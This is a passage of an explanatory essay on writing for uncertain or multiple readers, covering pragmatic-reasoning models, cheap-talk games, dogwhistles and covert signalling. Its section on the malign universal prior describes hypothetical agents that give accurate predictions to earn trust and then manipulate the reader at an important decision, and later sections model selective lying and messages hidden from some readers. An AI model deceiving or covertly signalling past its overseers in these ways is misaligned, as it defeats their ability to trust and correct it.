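The extra 0.1 comes entirely from a word the sender could have used but didn't. This gain is larger if the interpreter thinks the sender chooses words carefully. The blue square's probability is about 0.71 when α is 2 and about 0.89 when α is 4.

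The interpreter's expectations can also outweigh the inference. If people ask for the blue circle more than one and a half times as often as the blue square, the interpreter will think "blue" more likely means the circle.

The same arithmetic explains why the colleague became suspicious of the right-hand drill. Suppose three states are equally likely: both drills are sound, only the left one is, or only the right one is. The agent can write "Use the left drill", "Use the right drill" or "Both drills are fine", and advice to use a drill counts as true if that drill is sound. Read literally, "Use the left drill" leaves a probability of 1/2 that the right drill is faulty. But if both drills were sound, the agent would write "Both drills are fine" half the time and "Use the left drill" only a quarter of the time. If only the left one were sound, "Use the left drill" would be the only true message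 available. The colleague therefore assigns a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.8 to the right drill being faulty.

Drills are usually sound, so the colleague might start out 90% sure that both are fine and give each possible fault 5%. The message would then raise the probability of a fault in the right drill to about 18%, whereas a purely literal reading would leave it near 5%. The colleague has understood the hint but still thinks that both drills are probably fine. Scontras and colleagues note that this can happen in general, so a sender should not assume that a reader who understands a hint will also believe it.

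The basic model assumes that the sender knows the state. Scontras and colleagues drop this assumption by having the sender choose the message that brings the interpreter's beliefs closest to the sender's own. They measure distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ P(*s*) × log (P(*s*) / L₀(*s* | *u*)), where P now stands for the sender's beliefs. This sender wants only to share what it believes. The agent at the whiteboard cares about which drill people pick up, so it still has to work out what the colleague will do at 18%.

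### How far the reader reasons

The sender may not know whether it is writing for a literal or a pragmatic interpreter. Suppose it means the blue square, says "blue" and gives probability *q* to the interpreter being literal. If interpreters choose objects in proportion to their beliefs, the chance of success is

*q* × 0.5 + (1 − *q*) × 0.6 = 0.6 − 0.1*q*.

So the interpreter's type hardly matters here. It matters much more if interpreters always choose the object they think most likely. A pragmatic interpreter then always takes the blue square, while a literal one still has to guess, so "blue" succeeds with probability 1 − *q*/2. If the sender can also say "blue square", with a penalty of 0.1 for the longer phrase, that phrase always succeeds and is worth 0.9, so "blue" is the better choice only if *q* is below 0.2. With interpreters who choose in proportion to their beliefs, the full phrase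 is always better. The sender therefore needs to know both how deeply a reader reasons and how it turns beliefs into actions.

*Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024) tested such mismatches in a simulation. In each game, a sender identified one picture from a set of coloured shapes by naming its colour, its shape or both. The senders followed the formulas above and knew exactly what every word meant. Some wrote for a literal reader and some for a pragmatic one. The readers were neural networks that had learned the words from earlier games, so they sometimes got a word wrong.

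Senders who expected a pragmatic reader wrote less. With four other pictures in the set, they averaged 1.09 words, compared with 1.24 for senders who expected a literal reader. In the main test, Naszádi and colleagues took a network that had learned as a literal reader and either left it as it was or added pragmatic reasoning. It found the right picture this often:

| Reader | Sender writes for a literal reader | Sender writes for a pragmatic reader |
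|---|---|---|
| Literal | 85.5% | 80.5% |
| Pragmatic | 85.6% | 81.2% |

Naszádi and colleagues found that even the pragmatic reader did better with a sender who underestimated it, though they had expected matched pairs to communicate best. The sender's extra words helped when the network had misunderstood one of them. They chose the test's settings to make the difference between senders as large as possible, but found the same pattern with other numbers of pictures.

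Networks scored about four percentage points higher if they had reasoned about the sender while learning than if they had taken every message literally. Both kinds scored 1.6 points higher if they had learned from the wordier senders.

These results support writing for the more literal reader when in doubt, at least if the reader doesn't know the language well. But the simulated language had only eleven words, and Naszádi and colleagues point out that nobody could compare all possible messages in a larger one. Their pragmatic readers also had no reason to be suspicious of a long message, whereas a colleague who reads three careful sentences about the left drill may wonder whether something is wrong with the right one.

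A reader can also go beyond one step of pragmatic reasoning. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy, 2020) reanalyses an experiment with three faces. The first has a mustache, the second has glasses and a mustache, and the third has a hat and glasses. The message is "glasses". A literal interpreter gives the second face a probability of 1/2. With α at 1, one round of reasoning about the sender raises this to 0.6, because "hat" would have been a better word for the third face. A second round raises it to about 0.69, because the interpreter also considers that "mustache" would have suggested the first face.

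Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that extra rounds do not always improve communication on average, although many researchers had assumed they do. A round never lowers the sum of the randomness of the sender's choices and α times the expected utility, but the utility itself can fall while that sum rises.

Suppose there are two objects and two words, and each word fits its own object four times as well as the other, so a literal interpreter favours the right object by odds of 4 to 1. Each further round raises these odds to the power α. If α is 1.2, the interpreter's probability for the right object rises from 0.80 to 0.84 and then 0.88. If α is 0.9, it falls to 0.78 and then 0.75. It falls because a slightly careless sender makes the words less informative, the interpreter allows for this, and the next sender has less reason to be careful.

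People don't seem to reason many steps ahead. In the experiment with the faces, the standard model matched people's answers best after one round, with a correlation of 0.98, and its predictions eventually got worse as Zaslavsky and colleagues added rounds. A sender writing for people therefore gains little from preparing for a reader who reasons five steps ahead.

### What the reader knows

Two readers who reason equally well may still know different things. Kutlak, van Deemter and Mellish (2016), in *Production of Referring Expressions for an Unknown Audience*, borrow the example of telling a bus passenger to get off "one stop before I do". The words are clear but useless to a passenger who doesn't know where the speaker gets off.

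Kutlak and colleagues wrote a program that describes famous people to readers it has no information about. It estimates how likely readers are to know each fact about a person and how unexpected the fact is, and it decides how many facts to include. They compared it with an older method, the Incremental Algorithm, which in practice treats every fact in a database as known to the reader. Human readers identified more people correctly from the new program's descriptions and thought those descriptions were better written.

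It is less clear how well human senders do this. In the research that Kutlak and colleagues review, some psychologists suggest that people have a sophisticated ability to consider other minds but rarely use it. In one experiment, speakers often used made-up names for shapes even when they should have known that the listener had never heard them. Another team later re-examined the experiment and argued that the speakers were teaching the names, since they mostly used them when the listener had enough other information to work out what was meant.

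### Learning what kind of reader it is

A sender who writes to the same reader repeatedly can learn from the reader's responses. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi, 2005) gives a general account of this. It starts from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that acts over time in a world it cannot fully see. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state of the world and updates these probabilities after every observation.

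In an *interactive* POMDP, the state also includes a model of every other agent. The model may be a simple rule, such as "always takes the nearest drill", or a *type*, which consists of the agent's beliefs, preferences and abilities, and what it can observe. The sender might then assign a 30% probability to "the right drill is faulty and the colleague reads literally". After each observation, it calculates how likely each type was to act as the colleague did. It also works out how that type's beliefs would have changed, because the colleague has been learning too.

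Suppose the sender plays a series of games with the same three objects and always means the blue square. At first, it thinks the reader is equally likely to be literal, and guess when it hears "blue", or pragmatic, and always choose correctly. If the reader responds correctly to "blue" three times in a row, the probability that it is literal falls from 0.5 to about 0.11. This is below the threshold of 0.2, so the short message is now the better choice even for a single game.

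However, the sender learns this only by saying "blue" when "blue square" would have been safer. It could say "blue" until the reader first makes a mistake, and "blue square" from then on. With a pragmatic reader, this saves 0.1 in every game. With a literal reader, the sender says "blue" about twice on average and loses 0.4 each time. If the two kinds of reader are equally likely, the expected gain covers the expected loss when there are at least eight games to play. Solving a POMDP automatically accounts for the benefit of learning about the reader, because the plan covers the whole series of games.

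The colleague's type includes beliefs about the agent, which may include beliefs about the colleague, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop this nesting at a finite depth. An agent at level 0 treats everyone else's behaviour as noise in its surroundings. An agent at level 1 has beliefs about level-0 agents, and an agent at level 2 has beliefs about agents at the levels below it. The planner can then solve level 0 as an ordinary POMDP, use the solution to predict level-0 agents when solving level 1, and work upwards. Without a lowest level, the planner would have nowhere to start, and the agent could only approximate the best plan ever more closely. Even with a lowest level, the amount of computation grows quickly with depth. Ten possible types at each level can mean a thousand separate planning problems at a depth of three.

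Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi offered this method as a complement to looking for an equilibrium. A game may have several equilibria, as the signalling games did, and an equilibrium does not specify how the sender should deal with a reader who isn't following it. Their method lets the sender prepare for whatever reader it thinks it has, provided that the reader reasons less deeply than the sender does. A level-2 sender cannot represent a reader who also reasons at level 2, so it has no accurate model of a reader exactly like itself. Other theories use a prediction that remains correct when everyone has taken it into account.

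### No shared language

All these methods need at least one correct hypothesis about what the reader takes the words to mean. Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan asked what a sender can do without one. In Juba and Sudan (2007), in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, an extraterrestrial called Alice contacts a human called Bob by radio, and neither knows anything about the other's language. (Their more practical example is a computer that has no driver for a new printer.)

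Juba and Sudan first had to decide what would count as understanding. Suppose Alice uses "left" for right and "clockwise" for anticlockwise, and switches all similar pairs too. She and Bob might have a conversation that seems sensible to both. Since neither could discover the difference, Juba and Sudan count such conversations as successes. They ask only whether Bob gets what he wanted from talking to Alice.

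*A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) extended this to goals of any kind. Its model has a user with a goal, a server that might help, and the world around them. A referee determines from what happens in the world whether the user has achieved the goal. In the printer example, the user is the computer, the server is the printer, and the goal is to get the right document onto paper. The referee's verdict doesn't depend on what the messages mean, so the goal stays the same whatever language the server uses.

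The user usually cannot see the referee's verdict, so it needs a yes-or-no test that it can carry out itself, which Goldreich and colleagues call *sensing*. Sensing is *safe* if a user that is failing always gets a "no" eventually. It is *viable* if there is at least one server with which the user always gets a "yes". Viability rules out a test that always gives "no", which would be safe but useless.

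A server is *helpful* if at least one user strategy achieves the goal with it. The main theorem also requires that, for each server in the class, at least one such strategy gets "yes" from safe sensing throughout. A single universal strategy then works with every server in the class, even though the user doesn't know which one it is dealing with.

The proof relies mostly on trial and error. The user lists all possible strategies and tries them in order, moving to the next whenever sensing gives "no". It eventually stops switching, because the list contains a strategy that works and never triggers a "no". If it settles on an earlier strategy, safety guarantees that that strategy works too.

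This works only if early mistakes don't rule out later success. Juba and Sudan require Alice to remain helpful to somebody whatever Bob has already said to her, which excludes an Alice who stops replying for good after his first message. Goldreich and colleagues mostly consider goals that go on indefinitely, such as printing an endless series of documents. They count the user as successful if it fails only a finite number of times, even if a computer misprints a million pages before finding the right format.

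The agent at the whiteboard is in a worse position, because it gets only one attempt with the stranger. Goldreich and colleagues show that without sensing, a universal strategy sometimes exists for goals that continue forever, but never for one-off goals. Juba concludes in *Compatibility among Diversity* that devices need a suitable kind of sensing to work with a sufficiently diverse population of other devices. In the workshop, sensing could be as simple as staying to see which drill the stranger picks up.

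### What is possible without a language, and what it costs

Juba and Sudan obtained their sharpest limits in a case where Alice can answer hard yes-or-no questions and Bob, who has only a fast randomised computer, wants the answers. The dividing line is PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the question, with no limit on time. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, Bob has a strategy that gets the answers from any sufficiently helpful Alice. For problems outside PSPACE, he has no such strategy if the class of possible Alices includes, for every Alice in it, the versions of her that speak through any quickly computable dictionary.

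The limit falls there because Bob can check answers only to problems in PSPACE. An earlier theorem showed that a fast computer can verify answers to these problems by questioning a powerful but untrusted prover, using random choices that make a false answer very likely to fail. Bob guesses a way of translating Alice's messages and treats the translated Alice as the prover. If the translation is wrong, the answers will almost certainly fail the check, and he tries another. Juba and Sudan show that outside PSPACE, for every strategy Bob might adopt, there is an Alice who would help somebody else but leaves Bob with wrong answers.

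The main weakness is Bob's search time, which grows exponentially with the length of the shortest program that could interpret Alice. Juba and Sudan prove that some such growth is unavoidable, assuming that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every PSPACE problem. They imagine a family of Alices who each ignore any message that doesn't begin with a particular password. Bob learns nothing from a wrong password except that it was wrong, so he may have to try them all. For a password of 40 binary digits, that is about a trillion attempts, or roughly 35,000 years at one per second.

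A good guess about the reader helps a great deal. Goldreich and colleagues recommend trying the most plausible strategies first, because the overhead depends on how far down the list the right one is. A user who is nearly sure of the printer's format loses nothing by trying it first and can still fall back on the rest of the list. They conjectured that for some natural classes of server the overhead would grow only with the logarithm of the right strategy's position. This proved true for some simple classes, where each mistake rules out many strategies at once and the search becomes a standard problem in machine learning.

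The lecture slides *Semantic Communication* (2009) list the slowness of the search among the main criticisms of the theory, along with the question "Who wants to talk to a PSPACE-complete server?" The later work on general goals answers the second criticism, but the first still applies whenever the sender knows too little to order its list sensibly.

Juba and Sudan also stress that Bob may get his answers without having learned Alice's language. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) shows how widely success and shared meaning can diverge. In its simulation, two agents in separate rooms play Lewis's signalling game, taking turns as sender and receiver. A wrong action earns both −1 instead of 0, and neither sees what the other saw or did.

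After 10,000 rounds, the pairs coordinated perfectly. But in about half the rounds, the sender would have made the wrong move if it had received its own signal. This can happen because two agents may use one code for messages from A to B and the opposite code for those from B to A. As long as each reads the other's code correctly, neither has any reason to change.

When a third agent joined these pairs, the average reward after another 10,000 rounds was only 0.80, where guessing would earn 0. Groups of three who had all interacted from the start earned 0.99, their signals meant the same to the sender as to the receiver 98% of the time, and they adjusted easily to a fourth member. In a group of A, B and C, C has to read messages from both A and B without knowing which code applies, so A and B have to use the same code. The same is true for each of the three, so they all end up sharing one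 code. Three agents were not enough if two of them never interacted.

Good results with one reader are therefore weak evidence about how anyone else will read the same signal, including the agent who sent it.

### Readers outside the sender's world

*What does the universal prior actually look like?*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a case with no shared language and no feedback. The universal prior, devised by Ray Solomonoff, is a method of predicting data. It takes every computer program that could have produced the data so far, halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, and predicts the next data from the programs' weighted outputs. No real computer can do this exactly.

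Some short programs simulate entire universes, and Christiano expects agents with goals to evolve in some of them. If these agents discover that their physics is very simple, they may suspect that somebody outside is running a universal prior, that their universe is one of its programs, and that some rule reads bits from a place in their world as a prediction. If the person outside acts on these predictions, the agents have reason to influence that person.

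They cannot ask this reader anything, but they can consider which kinds of civilisation would use such a prior, what those civilisations would want to predict, and which places in their own world a short program would be likely to read. At first, they write accurate predictions in those places, because programs that predict wrongly are ruled out. When an important decision comes up, they write whatever would lead the reader to do what they want.

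Mark Xu's 2020 essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* roughly estimates how short such a program could be. Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid world with very rich behaviour, might need about 16 bytes, including a starting pattern and a rule for reading one cell. Xu allows 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe with agents in it. Xu guesses that the data leading up to an important decision would contain at least a million bytes of information, so a program that spelled it all out would be far longer. The agents can work out much of this data themselves, which adds nothing to the program's length.

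One objection is that the agents cannot know where the reader is looking. In a Turing machine with a separate output tape, the rules for writing to that tape are independent of the rules that run the simulated world, so the agents cannot learn from observation which event produces an output, or whether it counts as a 0 or a 1. Christiano replies that they don't need to know, because they can write in many places at once and only have to do better than the honest alternatives. A program that predicts a particular camera on Earth by simulating physics also has to specify where the camera is, which takes a lot of information. The remaining dispute is about which programs are shorter, which both sides can only estimate roughly.

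Xu discusses several other objections. One is that the simplest places to read may have started producing output long before any agents existed. Xu answers that "start reading at step *N*" can be a short instruction even for an enormous *N*, and that honest programs need a starting point too. Another is that simulating other civilisations would take computing power the agents might prefer to use for something else, although one investigation could serve for many possible readers. Agents in different universes might also push the same decision in opposite directions and cancel out, but Xu thinks a single simple universe could have most of the influence on any particular decision, because a program's weight falls so quickly as its length increases.

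Others doubt that this would be manipulation. If the universal prior is the right way to reason and it gives a high probability to being in a simulation that somebody interferes with, perhaps the reader should take that possibility seriously. Cole Wyeth held roughly this view but partly abandoned it in the 2025 essay *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Whether the reader's response is justified matters to anyone who might use such a prior, but it would not change what the agents should write, because their influence depends on what that response is.

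## Several interpreters at once

Adding a reader can change how the existing readers respond. A colleague who knows that the landlord also reads the board may trust a sentence there more than a private note, or less. So the agent can't always predict each reader separately and add up the results. That method is good enough for a thermostat and a camera, because neither thinks about the other.

### Roles in an audience

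The psychologist Herbert Clark and the sociolinguist Allan Bell both sorted listeners into four roles, based on what the speaker knows about them and intends for them.

| Role | Sender knows of it | Sender means it to take part | Sender addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Auditor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Overhearer | Yes | No | No |
| Eavesdropper | No | No | No |

Suppose the agent writes "Sam, use the left drill" on the board. Sam is the addressee, and the apprentice who works with Sam is an auditor. The landlord, who gets an alert whenever anyone writes on the board, is an overhearer if the agent knows about the alerts and an eavesdropper if it doesn't. Game theorists rarely need all four roles, so from here on *overhearer* means any interpreter that receives a message addressed to someone else.

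Bell's *Language style as audience design* (1984) argues that speakers adapt their style mainly to the addressee, and less, but still regularly, to auditors and overhearers. The rival theory was that style depends on how much attention people pay to their own speech. Bell had found that New Zealand newscasters who read for two stations on the same day, in the same studios, changed their style with the station, though they had no obvious reason to pay more attention to their speech for one than for the other. Bell also reanalysed recordings of one speaker who sometimes had noise in his headphones and sometimes faced away from the interviewer. Turning away changed his pronunciation of one sound more than the noise did, but the noise had more effect on a second sound, so this evidence is weaker.

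Overhearers are at a disadvantage even when nobody is hiding anything. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) describes a 1989 experiment in which Michael Schober and Clark had people match picture cards to a speaker's descriptions. Addressees, who could ask questions, made almost no mistakes. Overhearers, who heard every word but could not speak, got about 80% right in the first round and about 90% by the fourth.

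Rogers, Fay and Maybery (2013), in *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion*, found no sign that people write more for a larger audience, even though its members are likely to differ more in what they know. Students who described abstract shapes in writing for one, four or nine readers wrote about the same amount each time. In live text chats, groups of five did not write longer first descriptions of a shape than pairs did. The larger groups used more words in the end, but only because their members talked the descriptions over. A whiteboard doesn't allow such discussion, so the agent has to consider how its readers differ before it writes.

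### One statement for two readers

The speakers and readers in these experiments both wanted the message to be understood. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, consider a sender whose interests differ from one receiver to the next. The states and acts are the same as in Lewis's signalling game. Each receiver again does best by matching its act to the state, and doesn't care what the other receiver does.

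In state 1, the sender gets *v*₁ if the first receiver matches the state and *w*₁ if the second one does. In state 2, these payoffs are *v*₂ and *w*₂. A receiver who picks the wrong act adds nothing, so if the payoff for a receiver is negative, the sender prefers that receiver to pick the wrong act.

To see whether honesty is stable, suppose that the receivers believe whatever the sender tells them. In private with the first receiver, the sender gets *v*₁ for telling the truth in state 1, *v*₂ for telling the truth in state 2, and 0 for lying in either state. Honesty is stable if neither *v* is negative. With the second receiver, the payoffs for the truth are *w*₁ and *w*₂, and honesty is stable if neither *w* is negative. In public, the sender has to tell both receivers the same thing. Telling the truth then gives the sender *v*₁ + *w*₁ in state 1 and *v*₂ + *w*₂ in state 2, and lying still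 gives 0, so honesty is stable if neither sum is negative. If either sum is negative, the sender would lie in that state, and the receivers, knowing this, ignore the message.

| Case | *v*₁, *v*₂ | *w*₁, *w*₂ | Sums | Honest in private with | Honest in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | Neither | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | 2, 2 | First receiver only | Yes |
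| Subversion | 1, 1 | −2, 1 | −1, 2 | First receiver only | No |

Farrell and Gibbons illustrate mutual discipline with a firm that talks to a credit-rating agency and a trade union. The firm always wants the agency to think that profits are good and the union to think that they are poor, so neither can believe what the firm tells it in private. In public, a firm with poor profits could gain a payoff of 1 by claiming good profits and fooling the agency, but it would lose the payoff of 3 it gets when the union knows the truth.

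As an example of one-sided discipline, suppose the agent at the whiteboard gains 3 when its colleague finds the sound drill and loses 1 when a rival does. The rival should not believe a private tip from the agent. But the agent will not mislead its colleague just to mislead the rival, so the rival can trust what the agent writes on the board.

In the subversion case, the colleague's success is worth only 1 to the agent. The other reader is a visitor who is rough with tools, and the agent owns the left-hand drill. The agent loses 2 if the visitor uses that drill when it is sound, but gains 1 if the visitor uses the right-hand drill when that one is sound. When the left-hand drill is sound, writing the truth earns the agent 1 − 2 = −1, so it would rather write that the right-hand drill is sound. The colleague would have believed a private message from the agent but can't trust the board. Farrell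 and Gibbons suggest that the same thing happens to letters of recommendation when the candidate will read them.

The opposite of mutual discipline cannot happen in this model. If the sender would be honest with each receiver in private, both sums are non-negative, so the sender will also be honest in public.

Even where honesty is stable, the sender may prefer to say nothing. Suppose that, if told nothing, the agency would assume profits are good and the union would assume they are poor. A silent firm then gets 3 in either state, because the agency is right when profits are good and the union is right when they are poor. An honest firm gets only 2. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. If each would stay for an even chance of it, the boss can keep both by not telling them who will get it.

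This cannot happen if both receivers, left uninformed, would act as though the same state held. An honest sender can then always get the same outcome as silence by naming that state, so it loses nothing by being able to name the other. Farrell and Gibbons argue that silence would also be hard to maintain, because the sender could make an unexpected announcement and point out that it would want the receivers to believe it only if it were true. They leave open what a listener should conclude when a sender says in private what it could have said in public.

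### A reader who may not be there

Farrell and Gibbons assume that everyone knows who is listening. They do not consider an overhearer who may or may not be present, but their conditions are easy to extend. Let *q* be the probability that the second receiver reads the message. A visitor who doesn't look at the board takes the same drill whatever it says, so that possibility adds the same amount to the truth as to a lie. Honesty in state *i* is therefore stable if

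*v*ᵢ + *q* × *w*ᵢ ≥ 0.

In the subversion case, honesty requires 1 − 2*q* ≥ 0 in state 1, and the condition for state 2 always holds, so the colleague can trust the board as long as the visitor reads it no more than half the time. In the firm's case, honesty requires −1 + 3*q* ≥ 0 when profits are poor, so the agency can believe the firm only if there is at least a one-in-three chance that the union is listening.

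The agent acts on its own estimate of *q*, so an eavesdropper it has never thought of has no effect on its honesty, even if the eavesdropper reads every word. The colleague has to guess that estimate. If the colleague thinks the visitor rarely comes in, but the agent has just learned that the visitor is on the way, the agent will write that the right drill is sound when it is not, and the colleague will believe it. The second reader could also be the agent itself, if there is something it would rather not learn from its own note.

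### A laboratory test

In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2010) tested the theory on 48 Princeton students. In each round, a computer tossed a coin and showed the result to the sender, who sent the message "Heads" or "Tails". The students first played 18 rounds in pairs and then 20 rounds in threes, with new partners and roles each time. Each three-person game combined two of the two-person games, so comparing them showed what a second receiver changed. The table gives percentages of rounds. A truth rate of 50% would mean the message carried no information, and "followed" means the receiver chose the act that would be best if the message were true.

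| Game | Truth in private (first receiver, second receiver) | Truth in public | First receiver followed | Second receiver followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97, 96 | 100 | 98 | 97 |
| One-sided discipline | 96, 72 | 92 | 97 | 17 |
| Mutual discipline | 43, 63 | 94 | 95 | 92 |
| Subversion | 97, 72 | 80 | 22 | 69 |
| No communication | 72, 63 | 56 | 55 | 70 |

The senders behaved much as the theory predicts. The clearest result came from mutual discipline, where students who told the truth about half the time in private did so 94% of the time in public. Subversion made them less honest, but their messages were still true four times in five, so a receiver who followed them would have done well.

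The receivers were less successful. In the game of one-sided discipline, the second receiver followed the message only 17% of the time, although it was nearly always true. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these students looked only at their own conflict with the sender and forgot that the other receiver was keeping the sender honest. This can't be the whole explanation, because students with the same conflict in private followed the message 56% of the time. And in the subversion game, the first receiver, who had no conflict with the sender, followed the message only 22% of the time. In both games, many receivers seem to have treated a suspicious message as a lie to reverse, although in theory they should either believe it or ignore it.

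Receivers made fewer mistakes in later rounds, and improved most in games where their own relationship with the sender was a poor guide to its honesty. A sender should not count on readers who are new to the situation to realize that its other readers make it trustworthy.

### Finer information

With only two states, the sender in these games reveals either everything or nothing. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) lets the state be any number θ between 0 and 1. In its main examples, all values are equally likely. The sender wants both receivers to choose θ, but receiver *i* wants to choose θ + *b*ᵢ, where *b*ᵢ is that receiver's bias. Each receiver's loss is the squared distance between its choice and θ + *b*ᵢ, and the sender's loss is the sum of the two choices' squared distances from θ.

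Suppose the biases are −½ and ½. Either is too large for the sender to communicate anything to that receiver in private. But if the sender publicly exaggerates by Δ and both receivers believe it, its loss is (Δ − ½)² + (Δ + ½)² = 2Δ² + ½. This is smallest when Δ is 0, so the sender does best by telling the exact truth.

A sender that speaks in public behaves as if it faced one receiver with the average of the two biases. If that average is ¼ or more in either direction, the sender can't communicate anything. With biases of 0 and ½, for example, it could tell the unbiased receiver everything in private, but it can't tell either receiver anything in public. Goltsman and Pavlov add that the same analysis applies to a single receiver whose bias is equally likely to be either value, so a sender that doesn't know which of two people will read its message is as honest as one that knows both will.

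A sender can sometimes do better by combining public and private messages. Suppose two receivers have biases of 0 and ¼. The sender first announces publicly whether θ is above or below about 0.73. If θ is above, the sender privately tells the unbiased receiver its exact value. If θ is below, the sender tells the unbiased receiver nothing more, even though the sender and that receiver have identical interests.

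This silence gives the biased receiver a reason to believe the announcement "low". That receiver always aims too high, so the sender is tempted to announce "low" too often, but doing so also leaves the unbiased receiver poorly informed, which increases the sender's loss. The sender's average loss is 0.129, compared with 0.135 for the best purely public messages and 0.146 for the best purely private ones.

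All of this concerns claims that nobody can check. Goltsman and Pavlov cite later work on senders who can prove what they say. In those models, a sender may be able to inform each receiver in private but neither in public.

### Words that only some readers understand

If the agent cannot speak to its colleague in private, it may still find words that the visitor won't understand. Politicians face a similar problem when they speak to a mixed crowd. A *dogwhistle* is an expression that a speaker uses to tell one group something while everyone else hears something more innocent.

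Henderson and McCready (2020), in *Towards functional, agent-based models of dogwhistle communication*, model a candidate in the 2016 US presidential election who answers a question about vaccines by criticising "big pharma". They assume that the candidate's supporters all distrust corporations and that a minority of them also oppose vaccines. The model has three kinds of listener: members of this minority, savvy outsiders who know how its members talk, and naive outsiders who don't. All three initially assign a 40% probability to the candidate being both anti-corporate and anti-vaccine. The listeners then reason about the speaker much as in the Rational Speech Act model. After hearing "big pharma", members and savvy outsiders raise the probability to 60%, but naive outsiders only to 42%.

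The speaker adds up the reactions of the whole audience. As a rough illustration, suppose that each percentage point of extra belief adds 1 to the candidate's total if it comes from a member of the minority and subtracts 1 if it comes from an outsider. An audience of 20 members, 70 naive outsiders and 10 savvy ones gives 20 × 20 − 70 × 2 − 10 × 20 = 60, so the phrase is worth using. If five of the naive outsiders become savvy, the total falls to −30.

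Dénigot and Burnett (2020), in *Dogwhistles as Identity-based Interpretative Variation*, object that an earlier version of this theory needed a separate rule for each dogwhistle. It also allowed only listeners who shared the prejudice behind a dogwhistle to detect its hidden meaning, although savvy opponents can detect it too. In their own model, what a phrase means depends on what kind of person is speaking. For example, some American politicians use "inner cities" to talk about race without mentioning it. Two listeners each think the speaker is slightly more likely than not to be like them, and assume that the speaker wants what they want. The listener who would welcome a remark about race assigns that reading a probability of 57%, and the one who would object assigns it 25%. Because neither is sure, the speaker can deny having meant the racial reading.

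A duplicitous speaker, who wants these two listeners to understand different things, says "inner cities" about 75% of the time. The listeners expect an honest speaker to say it 35% or 27% of the time. A savvy listener who assumes the speaker is duplicitous thinks there is an 81% chance that the speaker wants only the racially minded listener to hear a remark about race.

Much of this 81% comes from the assumption. A listener who began by thinking that 10% of speakers are duplicitous would put the chance that this speaker is duplicitous at only about 20% after hearing the phrase once, because honest speakers use it too. This may explain why denials often work the first time, and why critics of a politician tend to collect examples.

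### When covert signals pay

Hidden meanings also have friendlier uses. A joke that depends on shared knowledge lets people with the same background recognise each other, while everyone else may not notice the hidden meaning. Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath (2018), in *The Evolution of Covert Signaling*, ask when such signals will spread through a population by imitation or natural selection.

In their model, a proportion *s* of people are similar to any given sender. An overt signal reaches a proportion *R* of everybody and shows them whether the sender is like them. A covert signal reaches a smaller proportion *r* of the similar people and nobody else. People who notice no signal are either *generous*, staying neutral towards the sender, or *churlish*, disliking anyone who has not shown themselves to be similar.

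Sometimes people cannot choose whom they work with, as when a teacher puts two students together, and it then costs them something if their partner dislikes them. Let α be the proportion of churlish people. An overt sender earns the dislike of *R*(1 − *s*) dissimilar people who notice the signal and of α(1 − *R*) churlish people who miss it. A covert sender earns the dislike of every churlish person who doesn't pick up the signal, which is α(1 − *rs*). The covert signal therefore makes fewer enemies if

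α < (1 − *s*) / (1 − (*r*/*R*)*s*).

Suppose covert signals reach a quarter as many similar people as overt ones do. If only 10% of people are similar to the sender, covert signals are better unless more than 92% of people are churlish. If 80% are similar, they are better only when fewer than 25% are churlish.

When people can choose their partners, overt signals always do better in the model, because they help similar people find each other. Being churlish is also an advantage then. Whether covert signals spread depends on how often people can choose and how well they can avoid those they dislike. In one example from Smaldino and colleagues, covert signals take over the population. If people in that example are better at avoiding those they dislike and nothing else changes, overt signals take over instead.

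The model assumes that dissimilar people never notice a covert signal, so it has no savvy outsiders. In *Strategic identity signaling in heterogeneous networks*, van der Does, Galesic and colleagues (2022) found that real outsiders often do notice. They had 481 politically engaged Americans choose tweets to share with audiences of ten, some of whom were political opponents. Each like earned the sender a cent, and each dislike cost half a cent or a full cent. From people's reactions, the researchers estimated that 80% of the audience notice the signal in an overt tweet. When the tweet is covert, 60% of the sender's own side and 50% of the opponents notice it.

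If *d* is the proportion of opponents and *c* the cost of a dislike in cents, the expected earnings per audience member are

overt: 0.8 × (1 − *d*) − 0.8 × *d* × *c*

covert: 0.6 × (1 − *d*) − 0.5 × *d* × *c*

When a dislike costs a cent, covert tweets are better once opponents make up more than 40% of the audience. When it costs half a cent, the threshold is 57%.

Participants shared 0.73 more covert tweets on average when the number of opponents from the other side of politics rose from one to nine. They did not do this when the opponents were more moderate or more radical members of their own side. The cost of a dislike made no clear difference, perhaps because it changed their possible losses by only 20 cents.

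They also shared 5.38 fewer tweets in total, which was the larger change. The formulas suggest this was sensible. With nine opponents and a cost of one cent, an overt tweet loses 6.4 cents on average and a covert one loses 3.9, so it is better to say nothing. At that cost, a covert tweet beats both an overt tweet and silence only when opponents make up between 40% and about 55% of the audience. Van der Does and colleagues say future models should include the choice of whether to signal at all.

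### Machines that write for one reader and not another

A program can learn to exclude a reader without anyone telling it how. Singh, Ding and colleagues (2023) based the experiment in *Know your audience* on the board game Dixit, in which a player describes a picture and scores if some but not all of the others can pick it out. The speaker, a captioning model, described a picture, and two listener models tried to pick it out of four. One listener saw the pictures normally, and the other saw them in greyscale, blurred, or cropped to the top-right corner. The speaker's reward was the difference between the two listeners' success, a method the researchers call *listener subtraction*. They trained only the small part of the speaker that connects its vision to its language.

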